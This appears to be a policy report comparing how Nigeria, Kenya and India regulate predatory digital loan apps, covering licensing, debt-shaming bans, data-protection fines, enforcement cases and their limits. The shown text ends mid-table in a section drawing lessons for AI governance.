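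The association also asked for a new order to stop enforcement until the appeal is over. The Sun Nigeria's *DEON battle shifts to A’Court as WASPAN moves to stop FCCPC enforcement* (2026) reports that the request went to the Federal High Court, while THISDAYLIVE describes a request to the Court of Appeal. Neither the request nor the appeal had been decided by 27 July, and no ruling seems to have followed, so the regulations appear to remain in force.

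### Whether the rules shrink credit

Lenders complain that the rules will cut off some borrowers. Usim (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Instant loans shrink as new FCCPC rules tighten lending*, that instant loans were becoming harder to get. The regulations require lenders to assess whether borrowers can repay, and Usim expects longer applications and more refusals, especially for people with unstable incomes or poor repayment records.

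The article is weak evidence that lending has fallen, because it gives no figures for loans or refusals, quotes no lender, and appeared only seven weeks after enforcement resumed. TechCabal reported this year that Nigerian apps were pulling back from small loans, but checks and debt collection were already expensive relative to such loans, regardless of regulation.

The complaint is still plausible for the smallest loans, which may not earn enough to cover a ₦1,500 credit-bureau check. A lender that charges 20 per cent and recovers nothing from the 7 per cent of its loans that default earns an average of 11.6 per cent of the amount lent. It would need to lend about ₦13,000 to cover the check. The average first loan in the Nigerian trial was ₦5,600, which would earn about ₦650.

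But a lender may not need a full check for every loan. The average person in that trial borrowed ₦21,300 over about three months. On the same assumptions, the lender would earn nearly ₦2,500 from that person, enough to pay for one check with about ₦1,000 left over. The rule would therefore be hardest on lenders whose customers borrow only once. Lenders could also use cheaper evidence of income, if the FCCPC accepts it.

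Researchers could test whether the registration rules are reducing credit by comparing the FCCPC's registered lenders with the 32 lenders that have central bank waivers. If the rules are reducing credit, lending to new customers should have fallen more among the registered lenders. The two groups differ in size and funding, so researchers would need to measure how lending changed within each group from before July 2025, and allow for the weeks when the commission wasn't enforcing the rules.

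The rules are also meant to prevent some loans. A lender that has to check whether people can repay should refuse some who can't, including those who borrow from one app to pay another. But a cautious lender may also refuse people who would have benefited from a loan, as the low scorers in the Nigerian trial did.

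## Kenya's licences and data protection fines

The Central Bank of Kenya licenses the lenders that run loan apps, and the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) punishes those that misuse personal data. By October 2026 the central bank had licensed 281 lenders, and debt shaming had probably become less common, although some lenders have gone back to it. Nobody has published a basis for the official claim that debt shaming fell by 75 per cent.

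### Opera's apps in an unsupervised market

Before licensing, a foreign-listed company could lend to Kenyans without any Kenyan authority vetting it. Opera, a Norwegian browser company listed on the Nasdaq exchange in New York, ran two loan apps in Kenya, OKash and OPesa, and others in Nigeria and India. In January 2020 the American firm Hindenburg Research accused Opera of predatory lending, putting the apps' yearly rates at roughly 365 to 876 per cent. Hindenburg also said that the apps advertised long loans but gave short ones, breaking Google's rule against loans due within 60 days, and that collectors contacted people in borrowers' phones.

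Hindenburg disclosed that it had sold Opera's shares short, so it would profit if their price fell. Opera replied that the report contained numerous errors, unsubstantiated statements and misleading conclusions.

Hindenburg's short position is a good reason to distrust its forecasts for the share price, but it matters less for the loan terms, which anyone could check by taking out a loan. The reported rates are also plausible. On a two-week loan they equal about 14 to 34 per cent of the sum borrowed, similar to what Nigerian borrowers have reported paying. Later in 2020 Opera moved its lending business into a separate company, in which it kept a minority stake.

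Opera's shareholders were better protected than its borrowers. American law required the company to publish accounts, and Hindenburg could make money by finding fault with them. Kenya's central bank had no power over the apps, and the country's two-month-old privacy law had no commissioner to enforce it.

### What the 2022 regulations require

Parliament gave the central bank that power in December 2021, and the Central Bank of Kenya (2022) issued regulations the following spring. They apply to digital credit providers, the legal term for lenders that work through apps or other digital channels and take no deposits. An applicant must be a Kenyan company and must submit its pricing model, its data protection policy and evidence of where its money comes from. The central bank vets the applicant's directors and anyone who owns a tenth or more of the company. A licensed lender also needs permission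 to launch a loan product or change an existing one.

Regulation 20 bans debt shaming. Lenders and their agents may not threaten a person's reputation, send obscene messages to a borrower's contacts, post personal details online to shame someone, or make "unauthorized or unsolicited" calls to contacts. The ban covers conduct towards "a customer or any other person", so it also protects relatives and employers who never borrowed.

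The rules on collecting data are looser. A lender may not use a borrower's phone book to send messages about a late payment, but it may gather whatever it reasonably needs for "credit appraisal, approval, disbursement and collection". A lender can therefore say it wants the contacts for credit scoring, and an inspector would have to catch it using them for something else. The 2026 audit found that many approved Kenyan apps request access to contacts.

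The regulations limit what a lender can recover once a loan is late, though they don't cap the price of the loan. The limit is the principal still owed, plus interest of no more than the same amount, plus reasonable recovery costs. Lawyers call this the in duplum rule. If a borrower falls behind while owing KES 2,000 in principal, the lender can recover at most KES 2,000 in interest, however long the debt runs. If the borrower resumes paying and then stops again, the lender recalculates the limit from the second lapse, which seems to give the lender a new allowance of interest.

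The regulations also restored licensed lenders' access to the credit bureaus, which the central bank had withdrawn in 2020. Lenders must share both good and bad repayment records, but may not report a bad record when the debt is KES 1,000 or less, so they still can't pressure defaulters on the smallest loans by listing them.

### A slow start and a long queue

By the end of 2024, almost three years after applications opened, the central bank had licensed 85 lenders, or between two and three a month. After that, it licensed more than nine a month. Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026) reports more than 900 applications since March 2022, so fewer than one applicant in three had a licence on 1 October. At the recent pace, processing the rest would take over five years, though many may never finish applying.

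The regulations give the Central Bank of Kenya 60 days to license a suitable applicant once its application is complete. In *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026), a July press release, the bank said that most of the remaining applicants had yet to send in documents. If these firms can't show who owns them or where their money comes from, the delay is keeping out lenders that shouldn't be licensed. The release doesn't give the number of applicants refused, so it is hard to judge how selective the bank has been, or whether it relaxed its standards when it began licensing faster.

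The queue protects borrowers only if unlicensed lenders stay out of the market, and some didn't. Mulla Pride was running two apps, KeCredit and Faircash, without a licence when the ODPC fined it in September 2023, according to TechCabal's *Kenya fines two digital lenders $20,000 for abusing user data*.

Borrowers can't easily check this, because the Central Bank of Kenya's *Directory of Digital Credit Providers* (2026) still lists companies rather than apps. Someone who knows a lender only as KeCredit must first find out which company runs it.

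### A loan book that doubled in a year

Licensed lending has grown very fast. Capital FM's *CBK* (2026) reports the central bank's figures for the end of 2024 and 2025, and The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026) gives the June 2026 figure, about $1.18 billion.

| Date | Licensed lenders | Value of loans (KES billion) | Loans or active accounts (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
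| December 2024 | 85 | 55.2 | 3.9 |
| December 2025 | 195 | 110.1 | 6.74 |
| May 2026 | 227 | 150.6 | 8.37 |
| June 2026 | 227 | 153.8 | Not reported |
| August 2026 | 252 | 165.1 | 9.6 |

(Capital FM dates the 85 lenders to the end of 2023, which appears to be a slip for 2024.)

The May and August figures are more likely to be loans outstanding than a running total since licensing began, although the central bank describes them as loans that lenders "had granted". A running total of short loans would be far larger than the amount owed at any one time, yet the May figure is slightly below the June loan book.

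Much of the growth probably comes from a change in what the central bank counts. A firm's existing loans enter the total only once it gets a licence, and the bank attributes the rise mainly to the number of newly licensed lenders. Many of these loans also have little to do with loan apps, since licensed lenders finance businesses, school fees and equipment, and many lend through phone menus. The average balance was about KES 16,300 ($125) per account at the end of 2025, far more than a typical first app loan. The household survey cited earlier found only 668,491 adults borrowing through apps in 2024, when licensed lenders had 3.9 million accounts. The loan book therefore shows how much lending the central bank now supervises, but reveals little about whether app lending grew.

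### From complaint to determination

People who suffer harassment can complain to the ODPC under the Data Protection Act of 2019, whether or not they are the lender's customers. The office notifies the lender, asks for its response and must finish investigating within 90 days. It then issues a determination, a written ruling that can order the lender to change its conduct, compensate the complainant or pay a fine. Either side can appeal to the High Court.

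The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note for Digital Credit Providers* (2023) says lenders need a lawful reason for each use of data, such as a contract or consent, and that consent has to be free, informed and specific. The office said its investigations had found some lenders routinely passing customer data to marketing companies without consent, despite promising otherwise in their privacy policies. The note also counts the names of a person's parents, children and spouse as sensitive data. An address book with entries for "Mum" and "Hubby" arguably falls under that definition, which would make copying it harder to justify.

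The ODPC found that Mulla Pride had obtained people's names and numbers from third parties and used them for threatening messages and calls, and fined the company KES 2.9 million (about $20,000). Mulla Pride challenged the penalty, and the High Court rejected its petition in 2025, according to Business Daily's *Spam messaging, doxing*. Three months later the court upheld a fine of KES 2.6 million on another lender, Ceres Tech, after three people complained about unsolicited promotional calls and messages. These rulings make the ODPC's penalties more credible, although it took about two years for Mulla Pride's to be upheld.

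The ODPC has penalised Whitepath twice. In 2023 it fined the company KES 5 million after nearly 150 people complained that Whitepath had taken contacts from customers' phones without permission and sent unsolicited messages. In November 2024, Whitepath called a man named Dennis Caleb Owuor and told him he had guaranteed a loan that was now in default. He said he had never agreed to be a guarantor, but the company kept demanding money. It didn't respond to the ODPC's investigation. Techpoint Africa's *Regulator fines Kenyan digital lender for listing guarantor without consent* reports that the second penalty was KES 250,000, or about $2,000.

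The second penalty was one-twentieth of the first because it concerned one person instead of about 150. That is fair for Owuor's case alone, but it meant a second offence cost Whitepath very little. TechTrendsKE reported that complainants named Whitepath and Mulla Pride again in 2025, along with Rocketpesa, Platinum Credit, Azura Credit and Credit Watch Investments. Complaints aren't findings of guilt, but Whitepath and Mulla Pride had already paid penalties for misusing contacts and were apparently still being accused of it.

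### Why the fines don't deter large lenders

The act limits a fine to KES 5 million or 1 per cent of a company's yearly turnover, whichever is lower. A lender with a turnover of KES 100 million can be fined at most KES 1 million, and the maximum stops rising once turnover reaches KES 500 million. Nigeria's privacy act uses the higher of its two limits, so its maximum rises with the size of the company.

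The maximum fine of KES 5 million is about 0.003 per cent of the market's June 2026 loan book. This comparison exaggerates how small the fine is, because no single lender holds the whole market. If the loan book were divided equally among 227 lenders, each would hold about KES 680 million, and the maximum fine would be about 0.7 per cent of that. A few large firms probably hold most of the loans, so the fine would be an even smaller share of their loan books.

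The limit on fines also weakens lenders' incentive to stop harassing people. Whitepath's first fine was about KES 33,000 per complaint, roughly twice what the average account owes, but shaming may still have been profitable because most victims probably never complain. Once a fine reaches the limit, further complaints in the same case don't increase it, although each complainant may still win compensation. A lender that expects the maximum fine therefore saves little by harassing fewer people.

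Losing a licence would hurt much more, since Google requires one to list a loan app in Kenya. Only the central bank can revoke a licence, and the 2022 regulations let it do so, after a hearing, when a lender harms its customers or the public. The ODPC handles most of the evidence of harassment, so the data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, had to write to the central bank about the two repeat offenders mentioned earlier. The bank does not seem to have revoked any licence in response. Kevin Mutiso, who chairs the lenders' association, told TechTrendsKE that "there is a perception that regulation can be managed" and urged the bank to act. His members would gain if it removed less scrupulous rivals, but he was also asking for tougher treatment of his own industry.

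### The claimed 75 per cent fall in debt shaming

Business Daily's *Digital lenders reduce shaming after controls* reported in 2024 that harassment and debt shaming had declined "by up to 75 percent" through joint efforts by the ODPC and the lenders' association. Kassait attributed the decline to the central bank's 2022 rules. The article gives no starting figure, period or method. The number might refer to complaints the ODPC received or complaints the lenders recorded. Because "up to" describes a maximum, it might also be the best result in some part of the market. Both organisations had an interest in showing that their work had succeeded.

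Later evidence doesn't settle the matter. Providers of digital financial services accounted for a third of the ODPC's determinations in 2024, when the office dealt with more than 5,000 complaints. Lenders therefore remained a large part of its work, but there could still have been a steep fall. To use invented numbers, suppose the office had once issued 400 determinations a year about lenders and 200 about everyone else. If the first number fell by 75 per cent to 100 and the second stayed the same, lenders would still account for a third. The category is also broader than loan apps, and some of the cases concerned advertising messages, not debts.

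The spot check of June 2025 gives more direct evidence that some lenders, including Chapeo Capital, had quietly returned to contacting borrowers' friends and relatives. TechTrendsKE doesn't say how many lenders the check covered, so it shows that shaming continued but not how common it was. TechCabal had already written in 2023 that some lenders had "resumed" harassing borrowers.

On balance, a fall is likely. Kassait still spoke of fewer complaints in 2025, and a licensed company has more to lose than an anonymous one. The size of the fall is unknown, and the 75 per cent figure is not a measurement of it. Mutiso's association planned to launch a complaints portal by June 2026 that would let lenders and the regulator see the same complaints. If the portal publishes complaint rates for each lender, it could provide the first usable figures.

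### The new rules of 2026

The central bank has replaced the 2022 regulations. In 2024 Parliament extended the bank's powers from digital lenders to all "non-deposit-taking credit providers", partly because firms were unsure whom the old term covered. The Central Bank of Kenya (2025) published draft rules in August 2025, and on 3 October 2026 Business Daily's *Thugge raises compliance fees for non-deposit-taking credit firms* described the final rules as newly published. According to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2026), the old regulations are revoked once the new ones are published.

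Unlike the draft, the final rules include a fine of KES 1 million for paying the annual fee late, four times the penalty Whitepath received for pursuing Owuor. The other main changes below come from the draft, so some details may have changed.

| Subject | 2022 regulations | August 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Every lender needs a licence | Firms with more than KES 20 million in capital need a licence; smaller ones can register |
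| Debt shaming | Ban covers the lender, its staff and agents | Ban also names outside service providers, and the lender is liable for what they do |
| Refused applicants | No duty to explain in the rules on credit appraisal | Lender must give reasons immediately |
| Data protection | Applicant submits its policies | Applicant must also hold an ODPC registration certificate |
| Apps | Applicant describes its platforms | Lender must also notify the bank 30 days before launching an app |

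Under the liability rule, lenders can no longer excuse themselves by saying that an outside call centre did the shaming. The duty to report apps could fix the directory's main weakness if the central bank publishes the names. Registration is riskier. It should shorten the queue, and TechCabal reported that under the draft the new rules would apply to the 574 applications then pending, while the 126 existing licensees wouldn't have to reapply. But small lenders would largely escape the vetting of owners and directors unless the central bank decided otherwise, and a firm with little capital can still harass many people. With average debts of KES 5,000, a loan book of KES 20 million would cover 4,000 borrowers.

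The draft also lists "unreasonable or unjustifiable charges" as grounds for revoking a licence. Parliament added this power in 2024, as Spencer West's *A Refresher on the Licensing and Ongoing Compliance Requirements* explains. It lets the central bank act against extreme prices without setting a maximum, but lenders can't easily tell in advance which prices it will reject.

Lenders are more worried about how they must allocate repayments. Under the final rules, a payment first reduces the principal, then covers fees and only then interest, according to Business Daily's *Unease over 'unclear' CBK rules on distribution of repaid loans*. If a borrower who owes KES 5,000 in principal and 1,000 in interest pays 3,000, the remaining principal is 2,000. It would be 3,000 if the lender took its interest first. Later interest therefore builds up on a smaller sum, and if the borrower then defaults,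 interest is capped at KES 2,000 instead of 3,000. Analysts told Business Daily that the wording was unclear, and lenders may respond by charging more in advance.

The central bank doesn't seem to have studied such effects. The cost-benefit part of its impact statement says the rules "will only affect banks which violate the Banking Act" and will not affect the public. The draft explicitly excludes banks, so the passage was probably copied from a document about something else. The statement also says there will be no additional regulatory cost, but Business Daily reports steep increases in fees.

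allAfrica reported on 2 December 2026 that a new bill would write the in duplum rule into the Consumer Protection Act for all credit providers. Licensed digital lenders have faced nearly the same limit since 2022, so the change would matter most for firms outside the central bank's rules and for any lender hoping to remove the limit by challenging the regulations.

The bill could also weaken the protection by accident, because it lets the central bank decide when a loan becomes non-performing. Under the 2022 regulations, a loan became non-performing as soon as a payment was late. If the central bank chose 90 days, a common standard for bank loans, a borrower who was 60 days late on KES 2,000 at 2 per cent a day could owe KES 2,400 in interest, KES 400 more than the old limit allowed.

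## India's rules for licensed lenders and the apps outside them

In India, a company could lend through an app without a licence by partnering with a small finance company that had one. Between 2022 and 2025, the Reserve Bank of India made licensed lenders responsible for the firms that run apps on their behalf, and barred those apps from reading borrowers' contacts. But its rules bind only the companies it licenses. The police, app stores and the government, through blocking orders, have to deal with the remaining apps. There are no good national figures on whether abuse has fallen.

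### Lending on another company's licence

The Enforcement Directorate (2021), the federal agency that investigates money laundering and foreign-exchange offences, described in a press release how this allegedly worked at Kudos Finance, a licensed company in Pune. According to the investigators, the actual lenders were 39 technology firms that officially worked for Kudos, finding and checking borrowers and helping to collect repayments. Each firm gave Kudos a large "security deposit". Kudos opened a separate account for that firm's app with a payment company, put the deposit into it, and let the firm lend the money through the app. The technology firms set the interest and fees, on instructions from owners in China. Kudos had no app of its own and very few staff, and took a commission.

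The loans ran for 7 to 14 days, and the apps deducted a fee of 15 to 25 per cent before paying out. A person who borrowed ₹10,000 could receive ₹7,500 and owe ₹10,000 plus interest a week later. The firms claimed to recover about 95 per cent of what they lent. The investigators said call centres kept recovery high by abusing the people in borrowers' contact lists.

In total, the technology firms lent ₹22.2 billion (about $300 million) in Kudos's name, although Kudos had only ₹100 million of its own funds. The same money was lent many times, so much less was outstanding at any time. If the firms made two-week loans evenly over a year, the amount outstanding would have been about ₹850 million, still more than eight times Kudos's funds. Kudos allegedly made a profit of ₹240 million and the technology firms ₹5.4 billion. Kudos's share was small, but it was more than twice the company's own funds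 and took almost no work, so a small lender could have good reason to risk its licence.

A working group set up by the Reserve Bank of India in January 2021 called the loss-guarantee arrangement described earlier "rent-an-NBFC". An NBFC, or non-banking financial company, is India's term for a licensed lender that isn't a bank. As at Kudos, the firm that carries the risk doesn't have to hold the capital that a licensed lender would. The group also noted that some licensed companies didn't even have a website.

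These finance companies did most of the very short-term lending. In the group's survey, loans of less than 30 days made up 37.5 per cent of the companies' digital lending by value, compared with 0.7 per cent at banks.

### Counting the illegal apps

The working group counted about 1,100 apps, more than 600 of them illegal, by searching app stores for terms such as "loan", "instant loan" and "quick loan", The Hindu reports. It counted each app once regardless of how many borrowers it had, so the figure doesn't mean that more than half of app borrowers used illegal lenders.

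Complaints are a slightly better guide to harm. Sachet, a Reserve Bank website where the public can report suspicious lenders, received about 2,562 complaints about loan apps between January 2020 and March 2021. Most were about lenders that the Reserve Bank didn't regulate, and many of the others were about apps working with small licensed companies. More than a third of all the complaints arrived in December 2020. The Reserve Bank warned the public about illegal apps on 23 December and told people where to complain, so publicity probably caused part of the rise.

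### What investigators alleged and what they proved

Police in Hyderabad began investigating loan apps in December 2020, after six borrowers killed themselves following alleged harassment. The News Minute's *Instant loan app scam* reports that police opened 30 cases and arrested 28 people, including three Chinese nationals. They found 211 loan-app firms. In a separate investigation, the news site found that the apps worked through shell companies with no real addresses.

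The police said the network handled 14 million transactions worth ₹210 billion (about $2.8 billion). The amount siphoned from borrowers was probably far smaller, although The News Minute describes the whole sum that way. A total of all transactions would include the loans paid out as well as the repayments, and money lent for a week at a time could pass through the accounts dozens of times a year.

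The Enforcement Directorate then built money-laundering cases on borrowers' complaints to the police. The table gives the latest known outcome of the main cases. Kudos may also be among the companies in the Hyderabad case.

| Case | Main allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hyderabad network | Technology firms lent through dormant licensed companies and harassed borrowers | Court agreed in August 2024 to hear the case |
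| Bengaluru network | Three licensed lenders let Chinese-controlled firms use their names for a commission | Court agreed in 2023 to hear the case; a higher court threw out the charges against the payment company Razorpay |
| Kudos Finance | 39 technology firms lent on its licence | Chief executive arrested in 2021; Reserve Bank cancelled the licence in 2023 |
| PC Financial Services | Sent ₹4.3 billion abroad for software services that didn't exist | Authority held the foreign-exchange offences proved in October 2024 |
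| Two companies founded in 2020 | Chinese nationals ran the lending behind dummy Indian directors | Two arrests in November 2024 |

In the Hyderabad case, which draws on 43 police complaints, the Enforcement Directorate seized or froze about ₹7.8 billion, and an official authority confirmed the orders to do so (Enforcement Directorate, 2024). Such orders keep suspected criminal money from disappearing before trial, but neither they nor a court's decision to hear a case establishes that anyone committed a crime. None of the five cases seems to have led to a conviction.

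This is partly because such trials are slow. The Enforcement Directorate's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) records 1,739 prosecutions of all kinds still at trial and only 34 people convicted that year.

The agency got furthest with PC Financial Services, which ran the app CashBean and was the Indian lending business of Opera, the browser company behind OKash and OPesa in Kenya. The Enforcement Directorate (2022) said that the company's foreign parents had put in ₹1.7 billion and soon taken out ₹4.3 billion as payments for software. Its Indian directors allegedly approved the payments without checks, on the orders of a country head who reported to the owner in China. In 2024, the authority ordered the confiscation of property worth ₹2.5 billion and imposed penalties of ₹21.5 billion, five times the sum sent abroad (Enforcement Directorate, 2024). An appeal against the original seizure was still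 pending.

Those penalties were for moving money out of India, not for how CashBean treated borrowers. The Reserve Bank had cancelled PC Financial Services' licence in February 2022 for charging extortionate rates and for using the logos of the Reserve Bank and India's Central Bureau of Investigation to frighten people into paying. The company held its own licence while it did this, so ending the rental of licences would not have stopped it.

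The Enforcement Directorate (2023) prosecuted the payment company Razorpay alongside the Bengaluru lenders, alleging that it had opened accounts for one of them without proper checks. The Karnataka High Court quashed the case against Razorpay in March 2024 because the evidence pointed at most to negligence, while money laundering requires knowledge that the funds come from crime. The Supreme Court dismissed the agency's appeal in February 2026 (Choudhury, *Supreme Court upholds quashing of money laundering case against Razorpay*). Prosecutors therefore can't use the money-laundering law to punish a payment company for carelessness alone. Nigeria's FCCPC had a simpler option and ordered payment companies to stop serving lenders under investigation.

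### The rules for licensed lenders

The Reserve Bank of India's *Recommendations of the Working Group on Digital Lending* began turning the group's proposals into rules in 2022. On 8 May 2025, the Reserve Bank of India (2025) combined these rules with some new ones in its Digital Lending Directions. The Directions apply to "regulated entities", which are banks, licensed finance companies and other lenders that the Reserve Bank supervises. An outside firm that finds borrowers, runs the app or collects debts for such a lender is a "lending service provider".

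With few exceptions, the licensed lender must pay the loan straight into the borrower's bank account, and the borrower must repay straight into the lender's. Service providers may not hold the money in transit or control its movement, even indirectly. Under these rules, a technology firm could no longer openly run its own lending account under a licensed company's name, which was central to the Kudos arrangement. The lender must also pay the service provider's fees itself, so an app can't add its own charge.

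Before the borrower signs, the lender must provide a standard fact sheet showing the annual percentage rate, which includes fees. If the borrower defaults, the lender must identify the recovery agent to the borrower before the agent makes contact. The Directions set no maximum interest rate, but they require lenders to record a borrower's age, occupation and income before lending, and to raise a credit limit only when the borrower asks.

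Borrowers also get a cooling-off period of at least one day, in which they can return the money and pay only for the time they had it, plus any "reasonable" one-time processing fee the lender disclosed in advance and chooses to keep. One day's charge on ₹10,000 at 36 per cent a year is about ₹10, but the Directions don't say how large a reasonable fee can be. The right is useful to people who borrowed on impulse, though it doesn't help anyone who has already spent the loan on something like medicine.

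The Reserve Bank restricted apps' access to data more than its working group had wanted. The group had warned that a "prophylactic ban" on permissions would hurt growth and innovation, and preferred better standards for privacy and security. The Directions require lenders to prevent their own and their service providers' apps from accessing files, photos, contact lists, call logs and telephone functions. The one-time access for identity checks described earlier requires the borrower's consent. Borrowers can also withdraw consent and have their data deleted.

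The list of banned data does not mention text messages. It ends in "etc.", so the Reserve Bank could argue that it covers them, but a lender that wants to read bank alerts could argue that it does not. The lender would still have to show that it needed the data and had the borrower's consent.

The most important rule is that a licensed lender remains "fully responsible and liable for all acts and omissions" of its service providers. The Reserve Bank can therefore hold a lender responsible for an app's harassment without proving that the lender knew about it, which avoids the problem that made the Razorpay case fail. The lender must also investigate a service provider's record before hiring it and review its conduct afterwards.

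How well this deters abuse depends on what the lender has to lose. A large bank would lose a lot from a scandal at one of its service providers. A company like Kudos risks little more than a licence it barely uses, and the technology firms behind it can look for another partner. The Reserve Bank cancelled Kudos's licence in February 2023, 14 months after the arrest (Reserve Bank of India, *Reserve Bank cancels Certificate of Registration (CoR) of two NBFCs*, 2023). By then the 39 firms had shut down and stopped answering summonses. The working group had suggested acting earlier, by reviewing the licences of companies that were permitted to lend digitally but had long not done so.

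The Reserve Bank also rejected the group's proposal to ban loss guarantees from unregulated firms. Service providers that are registered Indian companies can still guarantee losses up to a cap, but the lender may not treat the guarantee as a substitute for checking borrowers. These guarantees have a legitimate use because a firm that shares the losses has a reason to choose borrowers carefully, though it also has a reason to pursue repayment aggressively.

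The Directions give relatives and employers less protection than borrowers. If a lender rejects a borrower's complaint or doesn't answer it within 30 days, the borrower can take it to the Reserve Bank's ombudsman. The complaints procedure mentions only borrowers, so it may not help someone who gets a collector's call about a cousin's loan.

### A directory that the Reserve Bank doesn't check

Since mid-2025, the Reserve Bank has published a directory of the apps that licensed lenders use. Each lender enters its own apps and those of its service providers, and its compliance officer certifies that the entries are correct and that the apps follow the rules. The website then publishes the entries automatically. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) said in a press release that it would list the data "as is" and "without any further validation check".

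The directory's stated purpose is only to help people check an app's claim to work with a licensed lender. If an app names a bank as its partner but isn't in the directory, the borrower has good reason to avoid it. Borrowers can't use the directory to spot a licensed company that rents out its name, because the company itself enters the apps it works with. If the directory had existed in 2021, Kudos could have listed all 39 firms' apps.

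The working group had proposed much stronger oversight by an independent agency. The agency would inspect each lending app before any store could offer it, keep a public register, watch for later changes and withdraw approval from apps that broke the rules. The police could have treated any app without the agency's digital signature as unauthorised. The agency would have needed engineers and slowed down new apps, which may be why the Reserve Bank chose a cheaper system.

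Self-certification still has some value, because a false certificate gives the Reserve Bank a clear breach to punish. But others may trust the directory more than self-certification justifies. Google now requires Indian loan apps to appear on a government list, apparently this one, and a borrower could easily mistake an entry for official approval, although the Directions forbid apps to advertise it that way.

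### Apps with no licensed partner

An app with no licensed partner has no reason to follow the Directions, since the Reserve Bank has no licence to cancel. In July 2023, after the first rules were in force, IANS reported that an app called Cash Advance had drawn 1,977 complaints across India. That is more than three-quarters of the number Sachet received about all loan apps in the 15 months to March 2021, although the two figures come from different complaint systems. One woman received threats from Cash Advance's staff after repaying her loan on time.

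The two-company case in the table shows why these lenders are hard to catch. According to the Enforcement Directorate (2024), the Chinese nationals who ran the companies forced two employees to sign as directors. They opened cryptocurrency accounts in the names of Indian dummy directors, used them to bring in ₹35 million to lend in late 2020, and later sent ₹50 million of borrowers' repayments out of the country the same way. Someone logged in to the accounts from Hong Kong. The companies lent ₹492 million in all. The arrests came about four years after the ₹35 million was brought in.

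Foreign ownership is only part of the explanation. In January 2025 the Enforcement Directorate (2025) arrested four people who ran Indian companies, over what it called a fake Chinese loan-app scam. The case began with 11 police complaints in Kerala and Haryana.

The government can act faster by having an app removed. In August 2026 the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, a national body that supports the police, told Google to take three apps off the Play Store: Horizon Cash Service, Money Score Monitor and Zelicredit. Free Press Journal's *I4C Orders Google To Remove 3 Malicious Loan Apps Over Data Theft* says they allegedly took contacts, photographs and financial details and charged excessive interest. The Week's *Quick loans, hidden trap* (2026) gives a count of five apps that month, possibly including these three. Money Score Monitor, like Finance Simplified the year before, had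 a name that suggested something other than a loan app.

The apps were already on the Play Store when the order came, even though Google was by then supposed to require loan apps to be on the government list. An order to Google also doesn't affect copies on other websites.

Pudhari News' *Loan Apps* (2026) reported in August that the central government had blocked 3,718 apps and 1.575 million SIM cards. Those figures cover many kinds of online fraud, so they can't be compared with the working group's 600 illegal loan apps. They also measure official effort more than success, because a blocked app that returns under a new name can be counted twice.

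### The proposed ban on unregulated lending

The working group recommended a new law to close this gap, as JURIST's *India central bank working group recommends new law* (2021) reported. The proposed Banning of Unregulated Lending Activities Act would prohibit anyone from lending to the public unless they were authorised by the Reserve Bank or registered to lend under another law. Its model was a 2019 act that bans unregulated deposit schemes.

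Much unlicensed lending is probably illegal already, under the Reserve Bank's licensing rule or the moneylending laws that most states have. But the licensing rule doesn't cover companies that lend only as a sideline, and the moneylending laws vary by state while apps operate nationwide. A single national offence of lending without authority would let the police act against an app before any borrower received threats, whereas their cases now tend to start with a victim's complaint.

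The government published a draft bill for comment in December 2024, but Parliament does not appear to have passed it. If it does, the law would work best against people and companies the Indian police can reach, and less well against an owner in Hong Kong whose Indian directors are employees with no real control.

### Whether abuse has fallen

The best recent figures come from the Cyberabad police. Desai reports that cases involving illegal loan apps and recovery agents peaked at 246 in 2024, and that police registered 55 in the first half of 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 110 cases, less than half the peak.

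The fall since 2024 may reflect an unusually bad year rather than a large improvement. The years 2022, 2023 and 2025 together account for 360 of the 661 cases since 2022, or 120 a year on average, and the pace in 2026 is only slightly below that. Cases peaked two years after the Reserve Bank's first rules, so those rules can't have brought a quick fall in this area. The 2025 Directions, Google's tighter requirements, better police work and victims giving up on complaining could all have contributed to the later decline. Police had arrested only 24 people over the whole period and had traced another 45 suspects to places outside the state.

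The working group noted in 2021 that complaints to Sachet had fallen steadily since January. The decline was misleading, because loan-app abuse still led to hundreds of police cases in Cyberabad alone over the following years.

National complaint figures would be more useful if the Reserve Bank separated apps with a licensed partner from those without one. The rules give abusive operators a reason to drop their licensed partners and keep lending without them. If many have done so, complaints about licensed lenders would fall even though borrowers overall were no safer. The Cyberabad total doesn't show whether this has happened or borrowers are actually being treated better.

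## What the record implies for governing more capable AI

None of the three countries can yet show how much its rules have reduced abuse. Their experience is still useful to people writing rules for AI, because loan apps were an early case of companies using automated systems on millions of people with little supervision. The record is good evidence of how such companies respond to weak rules, but a much poorer guide to harm that no company intends, which is a large part of the worry about advanced AI.

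### Whether these are AI harms

A sceptic can describe loan apps as ordinary loan sharking done by phone. Moneylenders harassed families long before smartphones. People wrote the threats and set the collection targets, and much of the software was simple. Some lenders scored applicants with a few fixed rules, and a spreadsheet of phone numbers would have served a call centre nearly as well as a machine-learning model. The remedies also fit this view, since Kenya's ban on debt shaming and India's limits on recovery calls don't mention AI and apply however the lender chose its borrowers.

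Lending this small could not have reached this scale without automatic decisions and copied data. Suppose a Kenyan loan officer costs 250 shillings an hour (an invented figure) and spends 20 minutes on each application. Each check would then cost 83 shillings, but a 15 per cent fee on a KES 500 loan earns only 75. Without software, lenders would have turned most of these customers away. Collectors also depended on the copied data. Without it, it is hard to see how anyone could have sent obscene pictures of Bharat Motwani to 231 of his contacts.

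In allAfrica, Kevin Mutiso, who chairs Kenya's digital lenders' association, credits models with assessing all 8.37 million loans by licensed lenders. That is probably too strong, because the loans average about KES 18,000 and staff may well have looked at the larger ones. He is surely right about loans of a few hundred shillings.

The sceptic is right to blame the people who chose to make the threats, and the reply explains why those threats reached so many people. But both arguments are about harassment and leave out the harm that software causes most directly. A scoring system can refuse someone a loan because a stranger once defaulted on a loan using the same phone number, without anyone at the lender deciding to. These refusals led to no police raids or documentaries, and none of the studies described earlier counts them.

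Wrongful refusals by lending software and threats by debt collectors need different remedies. A rule on credit scoring might help people who were wrongly refused loans, but stopping the threats requires a rule on debt collection. Harm done by software will also become harder to separate from harm done by employees as AI callers take over collection, because a lender could then harass people without any employee making a threat.

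### How lenders used thin oversight

Lenders took advantage of weak supervision in at least six ways, and none of them is peculiar to lending.

| What companies did | Example | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Operated where no regulator had clear power | Opera's apps lent in Kenya before the central bank could license them | No licence required |
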